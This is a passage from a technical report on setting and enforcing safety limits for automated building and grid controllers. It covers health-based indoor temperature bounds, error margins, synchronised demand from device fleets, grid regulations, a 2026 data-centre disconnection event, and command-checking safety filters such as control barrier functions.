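Ventilation needs its own limit even if nobody expects the controller to change it. If the example house had two bedrooms and a floor area of 100 m², the formula would require about 25 litres of outdoor air per second. Warming that air accounts for roughly 15% of the house's heat loss. A controller that can close the vents and has only temperature in its objective would close them to save that energy. The house would become damp and mouldy, which WHO links to asthma and respiratory infections.

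Housing codes are a poor substitute for these limits because many of them regulate what a building can do rather than how its controller runs it. Los Angeles County's ordinance requires rental homes to be able to hold 82 °F (27.8 °C) in every habitable room, though small landlords need to meet this in only one room until 2032. The county's Department of Public Health will enforce it from January 2027. British Columbia's building code requires new homes to have one room that can stay at or below 26 °C. A landlord could comply with either rule and still run software that lets a bedroom reach 30 °C.

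### The evidence for 18 °C and 26 °C

WHO acknowledges that the evidence cannot establish the exact temperature at which harm from cold begins, and 18 °C is not a sharp threshold. WHO has moderate certainty that warming a cold house reduces cardiovascular disease, mainly because of findings on blood pressure. In one Scottish study it cites, people in homes below 16 °C had almost five times the odds of high blood pressure.

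Ade (2022), in *How Cold Is Too Cold?*, argues that the minimum temperature in housing policies has no evidence behind it and causes vulnerable people needless distress. This is a fair objection to setting such a precise number, and to telling people who cannot afford heating that their homes are unsafe. It is a weaker objection to a limit on software, which stops the controller from letting the house get cold without the resident's consent but still lets the resident choose a cold house. Requiring that consent is justified even without proof that 17.5 °C is harmful.

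There is less evidence on indoor heat. WHO (2018) found no eligible study of high indoor temperatures and mortality, and gave no firm maximum, partly because people adapt to their climate. Health Canada relies heavily on one laboratory experiment, in which 16 people aged 66 to 78 spent eight hours at each of four temperatures. Their core temperature and cardiovascular strain barely changed at 22 and 26 °C but rose at 31 and 36 °C. The experiment doesn't show where strain begins between 26 °C, which looked safe, and 31 °C, which did not, although some markers of cellular stress rose at temperatures above 26 °C.

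All 16 participants were healthy, and the air was at 45% humidity. Frailer people may need a lower limit. *Heat stress vulnerability and critical environmental limits for older adults* found that even minimal activity narrowed the range of heat and humidity in which older people could keep a stable body temperature. A trial, *Suitability of the 26 °C Indoor Temperature Upper Limit for Older Adults*, tests whether light exercise and an extra layer of clothing make a limit below 26 °C necessary. California's housing department recommended a higher general maximum of 27.8 °C. The scoping review *Residential indoor temperatures and health* found only fourteen papers that measured any threshold, and half of those concerned comfort.

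For a home with older residents, 26 °C is a reasonable, cautious upper limit for indoor temperature. The demand response event described earlier raised the cooling setpoint to that limit, which left no margin for a warmer bedroom or an inaccurate thermometer.

### Duration and rate of change

A minimum of 18 °C with no set duration rules out even five minutes at 17.9 °C but allows a whole winter at 18.1 °C. Most harm to people builds up over hours or days. WHO cites a study in which adults with chronic lung disease had better health the more days their bedrooms were at 18 °C or above for at least nine hours. Health Canada advises against temperatures between 26 and 31 °C, especially overnight and on consecutive days.

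*Coping with extreme heat* describes homes in Kolkata where extreme indoor heat never lasted more than six hours a day. That was too short to be life-threatening by thresholds measured in healthy young adults, but every home had a resident of 65 or older. Researchers have rarely tested long exposures in that age group. In the review *Experimental research in environmentally induced hyperthermic older persons*, only eight studies (about 5%) set out to reproduce heatwave conditions, with people at rest for three hours or more. Any limit on how long extreme indoor heat may last is therefore partly a judgement.

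Comfort also depends on how long a temperature change lasts. *Assessing thermal comfort and participation in residential demand flexibility programs* (Nambiar, Schiavon and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in three Alaskan homes that lowered heating setpoints by 0.6 to 3.3 °C for one to three hours. Residents never intervened during one-hour events, but they turned the heating up or used another heater more often as events got longer. In two-hour events, the size of the reduction made little difference. Three homes are too few to set a general limit, but the result suggests that a programme should cap the length of an event as well as the temperature reduction.

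WHO warns that unstable temperatures harm the heart and immune system but gives no limit for the rate of change. Health Canada cites an experiment with eight young and eight older men in which drifts of 2 °C per hour, between 17 and 25 °C, caused no discomfort. That rate is a usable first limit, although it is based on comfort and the experiment included no women. The example house stays within it, cooling by 1.3 °C per hour with the heating off at 20 °C.

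The cold limit for the example house could then require at least 18 °C in normal operation. If a fault or a higher-ranked limit forces the temperature lower, the house could spend at most two hours a day between 16 and 18 °C. Any drop below 16 °C would trigger an immediate alarm. The controller would not be allowed to use the two hours to save money.

ASHRAE (2015) similarly distinguishes three ranges for data centres: an allowable range, in which equipment has to function; a narrower recommended range, for reliability and low power use; and the operating range of an individual site. DCD's *The common misconceptions of using the ASHRAE thermal guidelines*, to which two ASHRAE committee chairs contributed, explains that the recommended range leaves a buffer for short excursions, such as during a cooling failure. An optimiser that runs at the edge of the allowable range to save energy has no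 buffer left if something fails. Its hard limit should therefore lie within the recommended range, and an alarm should sound well before the edge of the allowable range.

Operators can choose a wider range after studying their own site, but ASHRAE advises against a blanket increase in data centre temperatures. Warmer air can increase the servers' power use, which offsets part of the saving on cooling. The owner should also check customer contracts, since Uptime Institute's *New ASHRAE guidelines challenge efficiency drive* (2021) notes that new setpoints can affect service agreements.

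For hot water, the limit may include a deadline for heating the tank to a set temperature. HSE's guidance for workplaces and care homes is to keep the tank at 60 °C constantly. Many domestic heat pumps supply water at about 55 °C and periodically raise it to 60 °C, according to Brookes, Senior and colleagues (2025), in *Legionella in Hot Water Heat Pump (HWHP) Systems*. They report that ten minutes at 60 °C reduces even heavy contamination from 100,000 bacteria per millilitre to below 100. For tanks over 400 litres, France requires more than 55 °C and Germany requires 60 °C. The reviewers found no study that directly linked a heat pump water system to a case of disease, but they also found few that had tested for the bacteria.

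Where national rules permit periodic heating, the controller can choose the cheapest hour before the deadline. Without a deadline, it would postpone the heating forever, since every postponement saves money. Raising a 200-litre tank from 50 to 60 °C takes 2.3 kWh, which costs €0.70 with an electric immersion heater at €0.30 per kWh. If demand response switches the heater off at peak times, the controller also has to compensate, for example with a higher base temperature, as *Compromised Effectiveness of Thermal Inactivation of Legionella pneumophila in Water Heater Sediments* recommends.

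### Margins and what they cost

A controller that aims for exactly 18 °C will often end up below it. Mulayim and colleagues report that their MPC model's indoor temperature predictions were off by 0.41 °C on average, and their RL model's by 0.64 °C. Rounding the setpoint to the nearest half degree could add 0.25 °C, and a household thermometer may be half a degree off. With the larger model error, these add up to 1.4 °C, so the controller in the example house would plan for at least 19.4 °C. If the errors are independent and random, they will rarely all be in the same direction, so the square root of the sum of their squares, 0.85 °C, is a fairer margin. The planned minimum would then be about 18.9 °C.

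Neither figure covers every error. The model's error often exceeds its average, so a careful engineer would use the error that only 5% of logged hours exceed. If the thermostat is in a hallway that is always a degree warmer than the bedroom, the margin needs to be a full degree larger. Some errors are easy to remove. For example, rounding the setpoint up instead of to the nearest step prevents rounding from lowering it.

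The time between decisions also affects the margin. Near its limit, the example house loses about 1.2 °C in an hour without heating. A controller that switches the heat pump directly once an hour therefore needs about 1.2 °C of extra margin, while one that acts every five minutes needs 0.1 °C. If the controller only sends setpoints, a working thermostat will restart the heating between decisions.

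In the example house, each extra degree uses 1.6 kWh of electricity a day, which costs €0.48. The loss of flexibility can matter more. Suppose a three-hour demand response event starts with the house at 20 °C. Holding that temperature would take 4 kWh. Instead, the controller switches the heat pump off until the house cools to the planned minimum, then holds it there.

| Planned minimum | Electricity avoided during the event |
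|---|---|
| 16.0 °C | 4.0 kWh |
| 18.0 °C | 2.3 kWh |
| 18.9 °C (18 °C plus the smaller margin) | 1.3 kWh |
| 19.4 °C (18 °C plus the larger margin) | 0.7 kWh |

The smaller margin alone cuts the reduction available at 18 °C by over 40%. An owner who wants more flexibility can therefore often get it from a better thermometer or model, without lowering the limit. Preheating also helps. If the house starts the event at 22 °C, it can go three hours without heating and end at 18.0 °C, which avoids the full 4 kWh. With the smaller margin, it would have to start at 23.1 °C. Nambiar and colleagues found that residents of the Alaskan homes intervened less in three-hour events that followed an hour of preheating.

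Tight limits also reduce savings that come from colder rooms. In the Indiana house, the average indoor temperature was 19.9 °C under the constant setpoint, 19.1 °C under MPC and 18.3 °C under RL. When Mulayim and colleagues corrected for this difference, the savings fell by more than a third for MPC, to 11.3%, and by more than half for RL, to 8.0%. A buyer who plans to set a high minimum should expect savings closer to the corrected figures. A minimum that protects health does not guarantee comfort, since two of the discomfort reports came when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had said they preferred at night.

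### Occupants who need tighter limits

WHO says that older people, children and people with chronic illnesses may need more than 18 °C. Sweden's public health agency sets 20 °C for sensitive groups, and in 1987 WHO advised 20 to 21 °C in rooms that older people use. Health Canada cites a nursing-home study in which residents with dementia became more agitated during long periods below 20 °C or above 26 °C. Milder effects may begin at less extreme temperatures. In Hebrew SeniorLife's *New Study Links Home Temperature to Cognitive Function in Older Adults*, 47 older people were twice as likely to report attention difficulties when their homes were 4 °C outside the best range, though an observational study this small cannot establish the cause.

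Infants need an upper limit in winter as well, because overheating raises the risk of sudden infant death. The Lullaby Trust, a British safe-sleep charity, advises 16 to 20 °C in the room where a baby sleeps. Combined with WHO's minimum of 18 °C, this leaves a range of 18 to 20 °C. Preheating the house to 22 °C would exceed the upper limit unless a separate valve keeps the baby's room cooler.

For someone who depends on an oxygen concentrator, a ventilator or a home dialysis machine, the most urgent danger is a loss of power. The controller should be unable to switch off the circuit that supplies the machine. The panel limit also needs a wider margin, because the machine loses power if the main breaker trips. Some medicines weaken the body's response to heat, which is a reason to set a lower maximum indoor temperature in summer.

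The controller can apply these limits without a diagnosis. An installer can set the protective values, 20 °C in winter and 26 °C in summer, as the default in every home and ask the resident whether the heating may go down to 18 °C. A resident who refuses, whether because of illness or a preference for a warm house, does not have to give a reason. The answer can stay in the home's controller, so that a fleet operator receives only the amount of power the home can offer. The installer should ask specifically about babies and medical equipment, because the general default does not cover them, but the system still only has to store a temperature band or a locked circuit.

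Guessing age or illness from motion sensors or electricity use would be more intrusive and less reliable, and a wrong guess could leave a frail person too cold. A lack of complaints doesn't show that people are safe either, since Health Canada reports that older adults often don't mention heat symptoms even when they are under greater strain.

A protective default makes heating demand less flexible. With a minimum of 20 °C, the example house would have to preheat to 24.4 °C to go three hours without heating, which exceeds Sweden's recommended winter maximum of 24 °C. Two hours would require preheating to 22.9 °C. Paying residents to accept a lower minimum would recover some flexibility, but the offer would appeal most to people who are short of money, who may also live in the coldest homes.

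### When two limits conflict

When limits conflict, which one takes priority depends on what else each failure would damage and whether people have a substitute. In a large building, for example, fans draw outdoor air across a coil heated by hot water. If the hot water stops on a freezing day, the coil can freeze and burst. Frost protection then closes the outdoor air damper and stops the fan, even though ventilation falls below its minimum. Protecting the coil takes priority because a burst would end both heating and ventilation for days, while people who lack fresh air can open a window or leave the room.

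How long ventilation can stay off depends on the room. A seated adult breathes out roughly 18 litres of carbon dioxide an hour. Four people in a closed house of 250 m³ raise the concentration by about 290 parts per million per hour, while thirty people in a 200 m³ classroom raise it by 2,700. Ventilation can stay off for a few hours in the house, but the classroom needs open windows or an evacuation within about a quarter of an hour.

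| Conflict | What gives way | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum ventilation and frost protection | Ventilation | Until the coil is warm; people air or leave the room if carbon dioxide gets too high |
| Minimum temperature and panel current | Temperature, with as much heating as the panel allows | Two hours between 16 and 18 °C, then someone has to bring other heating or move the occupants |
| Minimum temperature and compressor rest time | Temperature | Until the rest ends, usually within five minutes |
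| Heating the tank to 60 °C and panel current | Tank heating | Until the panel has capacity, with an alarm if the deadline passes |

The example house cools by 0.1 °C during a five-minute compressor rest, so the rest can safely take precedence over the minimum temperature. The daily limit on compressor starts still ranks below the minimum temperature, because extra starts do no immediate damage, unlike restarting without a rest.

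Some conflicts between limits call for different equipment rather than a ranking of the limits. Water at 60 °C kills *Legionella* but scalds skin. *Flushing as a Control Measure for Legionella spp* reports that heaters in the United States are commonly set to 49 °C to prevent scalding and save energy, which increases the risk of bacterial growth at distant, seldom-used taps. HSE recommends storing the water hot and fitting a mixing valve close to the tap wherever scalding is a risk, which satisfies both limits. Similarly, frost protection must not turn off ventilation that a hospital ward or laboratory relies on to remove germs or fumes. The designer has to add a preheater or a second air supply, and the controller should not go live until that equipment works.

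## Limiting what many devices do at once

A controller can keep a house within all its limits and still help overload the local network. Electricity networks depend on diversity, the fact that appliances in different homes run at different times. Engineers size cables and transformers for the load they expect at any one moment, which is much smaller than if every appliance ran together. A fleet operator that sends one command to all its devices removes that diversity.

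### How devices fall into step

A fleet of 100,000 heat pumps that each draw 2 kW and normally run half the time draws about 100 MW, because about 50,000 units are running at any moment. The example house would match this pattern on a milder day. At 5 °C outdoors, it would need 3 kW of heat to stay at 20 °C, which takes 1 kW of electricity on average, so a 2 kW heat pump would run for half of each hour.

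Suppose a demand response event switches off all 100,000 heat pumps for an hour. Demand falls by 100 MW, and each house cools by about one degree. When the event ends, every room is below its setpoint, so the heat pumps all start together and draw 200 MW. At full power, each one delivers 6 kW of heat, twice what the house loses, and takes about 56 minutes to bring the house back to 20 °C. The rebound is therefore about as large and as long as the original reduction.

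The savings and the rebound both depend on the weather. On a mild day, when the units run only a quarter of the time, the same event saves 50 MW and then pushes demand 150 MW above normal for about 20 minutes. On a very cold day, when they run 80% of the time, it saves 160 MW and then pushes demand only 40 MW above normal, but for about four hours.

Homes that start heating at the same time also tend to reach their setpoints and stop at the same time. Their combined demand can then rise and fall for several cycles, until differences in insulation and use spread out their heating times again.

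A surge in demand matters less on a larger grid. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, has a record summer peak of 165,563 MW (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid*). A 100 MW surge is 0.06% of that peak, but it could be serious on an island or at a single regional substation. A fleet of several million devices would matter even on PJM's grid.

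### Random delays and staged release

The simplest remedy is to have each device wait for a random time before it restarts. If the delays are spread evenly over ten minutes, the fleet's demand rises by 20 MW a minute instead of jumping by 200 MW, and power stations and batteries can follow a gradual rise far more easily. But the first homes need about an hour to recover, so they are still heating at full power when the last ones start, and demand reaches 200 MW anyway. Spreading the delays over half an hour slows the rise to 6.7 MW a minute but does not lower the peak.

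To lower the peak, the fleet operator has to release the homes in stages, letting one group catch up while the others wait. The operator can set the waiting homes to hold their current temperature of about 19 °C, which takes roughly their normal 1 kW each. They should not stay switched off, because after a second hour without heating the example house would be at 18.1 °C, below its planned minimum of 18.9 °C.

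| Release after a one-hour event | Highest demand | Steepest rise | Time above normal demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 200 MW | Immediate | About 1 hour |
| Random delay of up to 10 minutes | 200 MW | 20 MW a minute | About 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Two groups, with the same delay | 150 MW | 15 MW a minute | About 2 hours |
| Four groups, with the same delay | 125 MW | 12.5 MW a minute | About 4 hours |

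The homes have to recover about 100 MWh in every row, and staging only spreads this out. But with four groups, the last homes spend three extra hours a degree below their usual temperature. The operator should rotate the order so that the same homes do not always come last, and keep some capacity free for any home that approaches its minimum temperature and has to heat out of turn. A long recovery can also run into the evening peak, so the operator has to plan it together with the event.

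A device can apply a random delay without any communication, which matters when the operator's server fails during an event. If every device is programmed to return to normal after an hour without contact, they will all return in the same second. Each device should therefore store its own delay and group number and use them after losing its connection too.

### Many controllers following one price

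Devices can also switch on at the same time without anyone commanding them to. Suppose 100,000 water heaters of 2 kW each need two hours of heating overnight. Spread evenly over eight hours, they draw 50 MW. If electricity is one cent per kilowatt-hour cheaper for two of those hours, each heater can save up to four cents by running then. If they all do, the fleet draws 200 MW. The simulated water heaters described earlier moved the peak in the same way.

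Better controllers can make synchronisation worse. Old mechanical timers drift, so they switch devices at different times, but optimisers that receive the same prices and weather forecast produce nearly the same plan. Each plan is correct as long as one home's consumption does not affect the price or the network, and that assumption fails when 100,000 homes follow such plans at once. A reinforcement learning (RL) controller can learn the same behaviour if its simulator contains one house and a fixed price series.

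Raising the price in the crowded hours does not help if every controller replans after each update, because the whole fleet may then move to the next cheapest hour, raise the price there and move back. An operator can reduce these swings by letting only a fraction of the homes replan each time, or by sending slightly different prices to different homes. Neither method guarantees a maximum load, just as a comfort weight does not guarantee a temperature, so a network that can carry 150 MW needs a limit set in megawatts.

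### Limits for each street

A limit on the fleet's total does not protect individual transformers. If the 100,000 homes are spread over 1,000 streets of 100 homes each, a street normally draws 100 kW for heating. With two release groups, it should draw 150 kW during the recovery. But if the operator assigns homes to groups at random, about 28 streets will have 60 or more homes in the first group and draw at least 160 kW on average. Dividing each street equally between the groups avoids this if the operator knows which transformer serves which home. Fleet operators often lack that information, which the company that runs the local network has.

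Australian network companies address the problem with dynamic operating envelopes, which limit how much power each connection may import or export over the next few minutes or half-hour. The network company calculates each limit from the spare capacity of the local cables and transformers and sends it to the home, where the controller can do anything within that limit. The company assumes that every home might reach its limit at once, so the fleet's behaviour no longer has to be predictable.

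Most of these envelopes currently limit exports from rooftop solar panels. In South Australia, a home with a flexible connection can export up to 10 kW per phase when the network has room, and the limit can fall to 1.5 kW when it does not. If the home loses contact with the network company, its limit drops to 1.5 kW. Applying envelopes to heating takes more care. If a street has 150 kW to spare, the network company could allow each of its 100 homes 1.5 kW. That suits a heat pump with a variable-speed compressor, but a unit that draws either 2 kW or nothing could not run. For such units, the company would have to allow 2 kW to 75 homes at a time and rotate which homes receive it.

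Several Australian states also require an emergency backstop, which lets the network company turn down or switch off rooftop solar panels remotely when the national market operator declares an emergency. It is a last resort for mild, sunny days, when the panels can supply so much of the demand that too few controllable power stations stay running to keep the grid stable. The backstop works regardless of what the household's energy software has planned. Victoria has required it for new and replacement household systems since October 2024.

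### Limits in British and German law

In Great Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) require private car chargers to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before starting to charge or changing their charging rate (regulation 11). Chargers must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and an operator must be able to change the maximum remotely. The delay does not apply if another system has already added an equivalent one, or while the charger provides certain "response" services to the grid, because a delay would defeat their purpose.

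One reason the delay is necessary is that, under the same regulations, chargers come with default charging hours outside the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 am and 4 to 10 pm. These defaults move charging away from the peak but also encourage many cars to start at the same moment. If 100,000 chargers of 7 kW started at midnight, they would add 700 MW at once. The standard delay would reduce this to 70 MW a minute, and the longest delay to about 23 MW a minute. As with the heat pumps, the total would still reach 700 MW if the cars needed more than half an hour of charging.

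The owner can cancel the delay each time and override demand response, but the charger must refuse an override that could endanger someone's health or safety. It must also be able to charge a car after losing its network connection. These rules protect the driver well, but they protect the grid only as long as most owners leave the delay in place and nobody shortens it remotely by mistake.

Germany limits power instead of timing. Section 14a of the Energy Industry Act covers car chargers, heat pumps, air conditioning and batteries that can draw more than 4.2 kW. Bundesnetzagentur's *Anlage 1 zum Beschluss BK6-22-300* (2023), an annex to the energy regulator's decision, counts a heat pump together with its electric backup heater. When the local network is close to overload, its operator can reduce how much power these devices draw. Customers pay lower network charges in return. Stadtwerke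 Bamberg (2025), a municipal network operator, describes the scheme as a stopgap until it can expand its network, because expansion is slow and expensive and skilled workers are scarce.

The law does not allow the operator to switch the devices off completely, according to the energy supplier Ohra Energie. envelio, which makes software for network operators, gives the guaranteed minimum for a directly controlled device as 4.2 kW, with an exception for heat pumps. Heat pumps above 11 kW keep 40% of their rated power. If a home's energy management system controls several devices, the home receives one combined allowance, and the system divides it among them. For a car charger and a smaller heat pump, the allowance is about 7.6 kW. The supervisory controller should treat the allowance as a hard limit and power the heating before charging the car.

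The 4.2 kW minimum is generous for a house like the example, which needs 1.33 kW of electricity to stay at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outdoors. If the heat pump failed, the backup heater alone could just cover the 4 kW of heat that the house loses. At −12 °C the house would lose 6.4 kW, which the backup heater could not supply from 4.2 kW of electricity, though a heat pump with an efficiency of two could.

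The minimum also lets the network operator plan for a worst case. A hundred 11 kW car chargers could draw 1,100 kW together, but at most 420 kW under an order. When the operator lifts the order, the devices can all return to full power at once, so the end of the restriction needs a random delay or a staged release, just as the end of a demand response event does.

### When data centres disconnect together

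The clearest recent example of many loads acting at once involved data centres. At about 7:55 on the morning of 22 July 2026, data centres in Northern Virginia disconnected from the PJM grid. They removed about 3,800 MW of demand, the largest such event in PJM's history, according to Howland (2026) in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*. This is equivalent to 1.9 million of the 2 kW heat pumps stopping at the same moment. McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, reports a voltage disturbance that reached from Washington to Chicago. The trigger was a routine fault on a transmission line, which the grid's protection had cleared correctly, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM* (2026).

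Some grid faults make the voltage dip briefly over a wide area. Data centres protect their servers by switching to batteries or generators when the voltage falls too far, which removes their demand from the grid. This is reasonable for one site, but when many sites with similar settings experience the same dip, they all switch at once and leave the grid with too much generation.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, had warned of this for some time. Lauby (2026), in *NERC Large Load Actions*, traces NERC's work on the problem to a loss of data centre load in July 2024. NERC (2026) told its board that the planning studies in use had not predicted such losses. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that these load reductions happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond. On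 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, for the third time in its history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026).

The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions for grid planners and operators. They should find out at what voltage and frequency each data centre disconnects, when it reconnects, and how many megawatts per minute it can ramp up or down. They should then study which single faults could make many sites disconnect together. New sites should be tested before they enter service, including with a 10% rise and a 10% fall in voltage where possible, while the computing equipment is running. NERC also wants fault recorders at data centres and direct communication between the grid's control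 rooms and the sites.

NERC wants planners to review their studies when a data centre changes the settings of its electrical or computing equipment, or when its purpose changes, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. A new version of the AI software that schedules computing or cooling could change how quickly the site's demand rises or falls. The site's owner should therefore ask the network company before installing an update whether it counts as such a change.

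The alert is not binding. Grid companies had to acknowledge it and report on their progress by 3 August, but they face no penalty for leaving the actions undone. The July event took place before that deadline. Mandatory standards are now in development. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) describes a draft for computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the federal regulator in November.

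### Data centres as flexible demand

The same sites could help the grid if they reduced their demand gradually and on request. OpenAI plans a campus in Effingham County, Georgia, that will need about 3,200 MW. Under a 25-year agreement with Georgia Power, the local utility, the campus will provide up to 1,000 MW of demand response, and the utility can reduce the power it delivers at certain times. A fleet operator would have to switch off a million of the heat pumps in the earlier example to match that 1,000 MW. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* that it would seek similar arrangements for its future campuses. The pledge covers US campuses that the company develops directly (Geman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*).

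A data centre can pause or slow jobs such as training a model for academic research, and redirect users' queries to sites where the grid is under less strain, according to Varun Sivaram, whose company Emerald AI sells software to do this (Fortune, 2025). He estimates that data centres would need to do this less than 2% of the time, or at most about 175 hours a year. Redirected queries still use electricity, so if several companies send theirs to the same uncongested region, they repeat the problem of the water heaters that all ran in the cheapest hour.

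The published tests are much smaller than the Georgia commitment. NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress* reports that Emerald AI's software cut the power of a cluster of 256 processors in Phoenix by 25% for three hours. At roughly 1 kW per processor, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about 64 kW. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* describes fast reductions on a 70 MW data centre testbed. In Georgia, the full reduction would be 31% of the campus's demand, and power will arrive only in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026). The 1,000 MW is therefore a contractual promise that nobody can yet test at full scale. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (2026), OpenAI says that flexibility cannot replace investment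 in new supply and transmission.

The speed of the reduction needs a limit as well as its size. A campus that dropped 1,000 MW in one second would cause a smaller version of the July event. At 20 MW a minute, the reduction would take 50 minutes, so the utility would have to request it about an hour ahead. The return to full power needs its own limit, but the overshoot should be smaller than with heat pumps because a training cluster that normally runs near full power cannot run at double power to catch up. The delayed work finishes later. The site's controller should reduce computing first and let cooling follow, since servers running without enough cooling soon overheat.

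### Keeping grid protection independent

Every limit described so far depends on software, data or a communication link, any of which can fail. Protective relays provide a backup. They measure current, voltage or frequency and open a circuit breaker when the reading crosses a set threshold. Automatic load shedding uses relays across a whole grid. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency falls, and relays disconnect blocks of customers to stop the fall. In continental Europe, where the normal frequency is 50 Hz, relays disconnect the first blocks at 49 Hz.

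Speed is one reason to keep this equipment separate from the AI. A relay acts on a local measurement in a fraction of a second, while a fleet command has to travel through servers and home internet connections. More importantly, a shared fault could disable both the AI controller and the relays. Suppose the controller breaches a limit once in 1,000 days and a relay fails to act once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, they happen together about once in a million days, but if one faulty software update can cause both, they could happen together as often as once in 1,000 days. The AI should therefore be unable to change relay settings or block a trip, and the relays should use their own sensors and power supply. The AI may read the relays' status and reduce demand early enough that they never have to act.

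Even with separate equipment, the fleet operator and network engineers need to exchange information. The engineers choose which blocks to disconnect by how much demand each one usually carries. If they count on 100 MW from the heat pump fleet and a demand response event has already switched it off, disconnecting those homes will barely reduce demand. When the power returns, all the heat pumps will start together and draw 200 MW. The fleet operator should report in real time how much demand it has already removed, and the engineers should ensure that the disconnection scheme still works without the fleet.

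Someone who gained control of a fleet's command system could also deliberately switch every device at once, so the delays and power limits should be built into the devices or the network, where that system cannot change them.

Independent protection also needs to be coordinated across sites. In the July disconnection, the data centres' protection systems acted in unison without an AI because they had similar settings and responded to the same voltage dip. Each site's settings should let it stay connected through ordinary faults and disconnect only when its equipment is at risk. The network company can check this only if it has the settings for all the sites in its area and studies them together.

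## Checking every command before it reaches equipment

A minimum temperature or a power limit has no effect unless each command is checked against it. A safety filter between the controller and the equipment does this, and passes, corrects or refuses each command. The filter should be separate from the AI, because training can make a controller respect a limit most of the time but cannot guarantee this at any particular step.

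### Why penalties do not guarantee a safe step

A penalty in the reward makes violations less common but does not rule any of them out. Training raises the average reward over the situations the simulator produces, and a rare situation barely affects that average. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) points to a similar weakness in methods that cap the expected total violation, such as the Lagrange multipliers described earlier. A controller can stay under the cap on average and still let a house get very cold once.

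In building simulations, controllers trained with rewards for respecting a limit can still break it. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) trained two RL controllers for eight zones of a residential site in Morocco, with a penalty for each degree outside a band of 20 to 26 °C. The one that did better on comfort still left at least one zone outside the band in 15.4% of time steps, compared with 46.6% for simple rules. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) trained a heating controller to limit its energy use when the grid operator asked. The reward prioritized those requests over comfort, but the controller still failed to meet some of them.

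Language-model agents can also give different answers in the same situation. Neubauer and colleagues cite a multi-agent system whose recommendations varied from run to run. A good answer in a test therefore does not guarantee the same answer in operation.

### Lists, ranges and rate limits

The simplest filter lists the values that the AI may write and the allowed range for each. For the example house, the list could contain only the room setpoint, with a range of 18 to 24 °C. The AI then cannot change the compressor's rest time or the panel limit. This filter needs no model of the house, and an engineer can test it thoroughly by trying values on either side of each bound.

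When a value is out of range, the filter can refuse it or clip it, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted value. Clipping suits small overshoots, but large ones usually come from an error that clipping would hide. If a software update switches the controller to Fahrenheit and it sends 70 instead of 21, clipping to an upper limit of 24 °C produces a plausible setpoint and nobody notices. A filter that clips values within half a degree of the range and refuses the rest would expose the fault. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) reported a similar problem in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, where some sensors used different units from the limits they were supposed to be checked against.

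A range check tests each value on its own, so a controller could switch between 18 and 24 °C every five minutes without failing the check, and wear out the compressor. Rate limits prevent this by setting a maximum step, a minimum wait between changes and a maximum total change over a longer period. The limit on total change is easy to forget, but without it or a lower bound, a setpoint limited to steps of half a degree an hour can still fall from 20 °C to 12 °C in 16 hours.

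Rate limits can be harmful when conditions are already unsafe, because they slow the recovery. If a fault leaves the setpoint at 12 °C, a limit of 0.5 °C per hour delays its return to 18 °C by 12 hours. Changes that bring a protected quantity back towards safety should therefore be exempt, unless the equipment needs time between changes, as a compressor does.

### Projection to the nearest safe command

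Some limits apply to several commands together. Suppose a home may draw 7.6 kW for its car charger and heat pump combined, and the controller proposes 7 kW for the car and 2 kW for the heat pump. Each value is within its own range, but the total is 1.4 kW too high. Projection finds the permitted combination that is closest to the proposal:

minimise (change in charging)² + (change in heating)², subject to every limit

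The solution takes 0.7 kW from each device because the formula gives a kilowatt of heating and a kilowatt of charging equal weight. That leaves the heat pump with 1.3 kW, slightly less than the example house needs to stay at 20 °C, so the house cools a little to let the car charge faster. If the engineer multiplies the heating term by ten, the filter takes 1.27 kW from the car and only 0.13 kW from the heat pump. A filter can therefore contain its own trade-offs, and changes to them need the same approval as changes to the objective.

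Projection can also produce a command that the equipment cannot carry out. Many heat pumps cannot run below a minimum power, and a filter that rounds 0.3 kW to the nearest available value may round it to zero. To keep the temperature from falling below a minimum, the filter has to round up.

If the limits conflict, there is no permitted command to project to. The filter that Kushwaha and Biron use then breaks a limit by as little as possible, using an exact penalty like the one described for MPC. The operator should log every such step, because the filter provides no guarantees while it is breaking a limit.

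### Control barrier functions

None of these checks connects a heating command to the temperature that follows from it. Turning the heat pump off is always within its power range, but at 18.6 °C it could soon take the house below 18 °C. A control barrier function makes the connection. It is a number, h, that is positive while the house is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a floor of 18 °C:

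h = T − 18

The filter accepts a command only if its model of the house predicts that:

h at the next step ≥ (1 − η) × h now

Here η, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the margin that the house may lose in one step. If h starts positive and the rule holds at every step, h never becomes negative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this step-by-step version as a natural fit for RL and MPC because both make decisions at intervals. When a command breaks the rule, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that follows the rule.

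Suppose the example house is at 18.6 °C, the filter acts every 15 minutes and η is 0.3. The margin is 0.6 °C and may shrink by at most 30%, to 0.42 °C, so the house must be at 18.42 °C or more at the next step.

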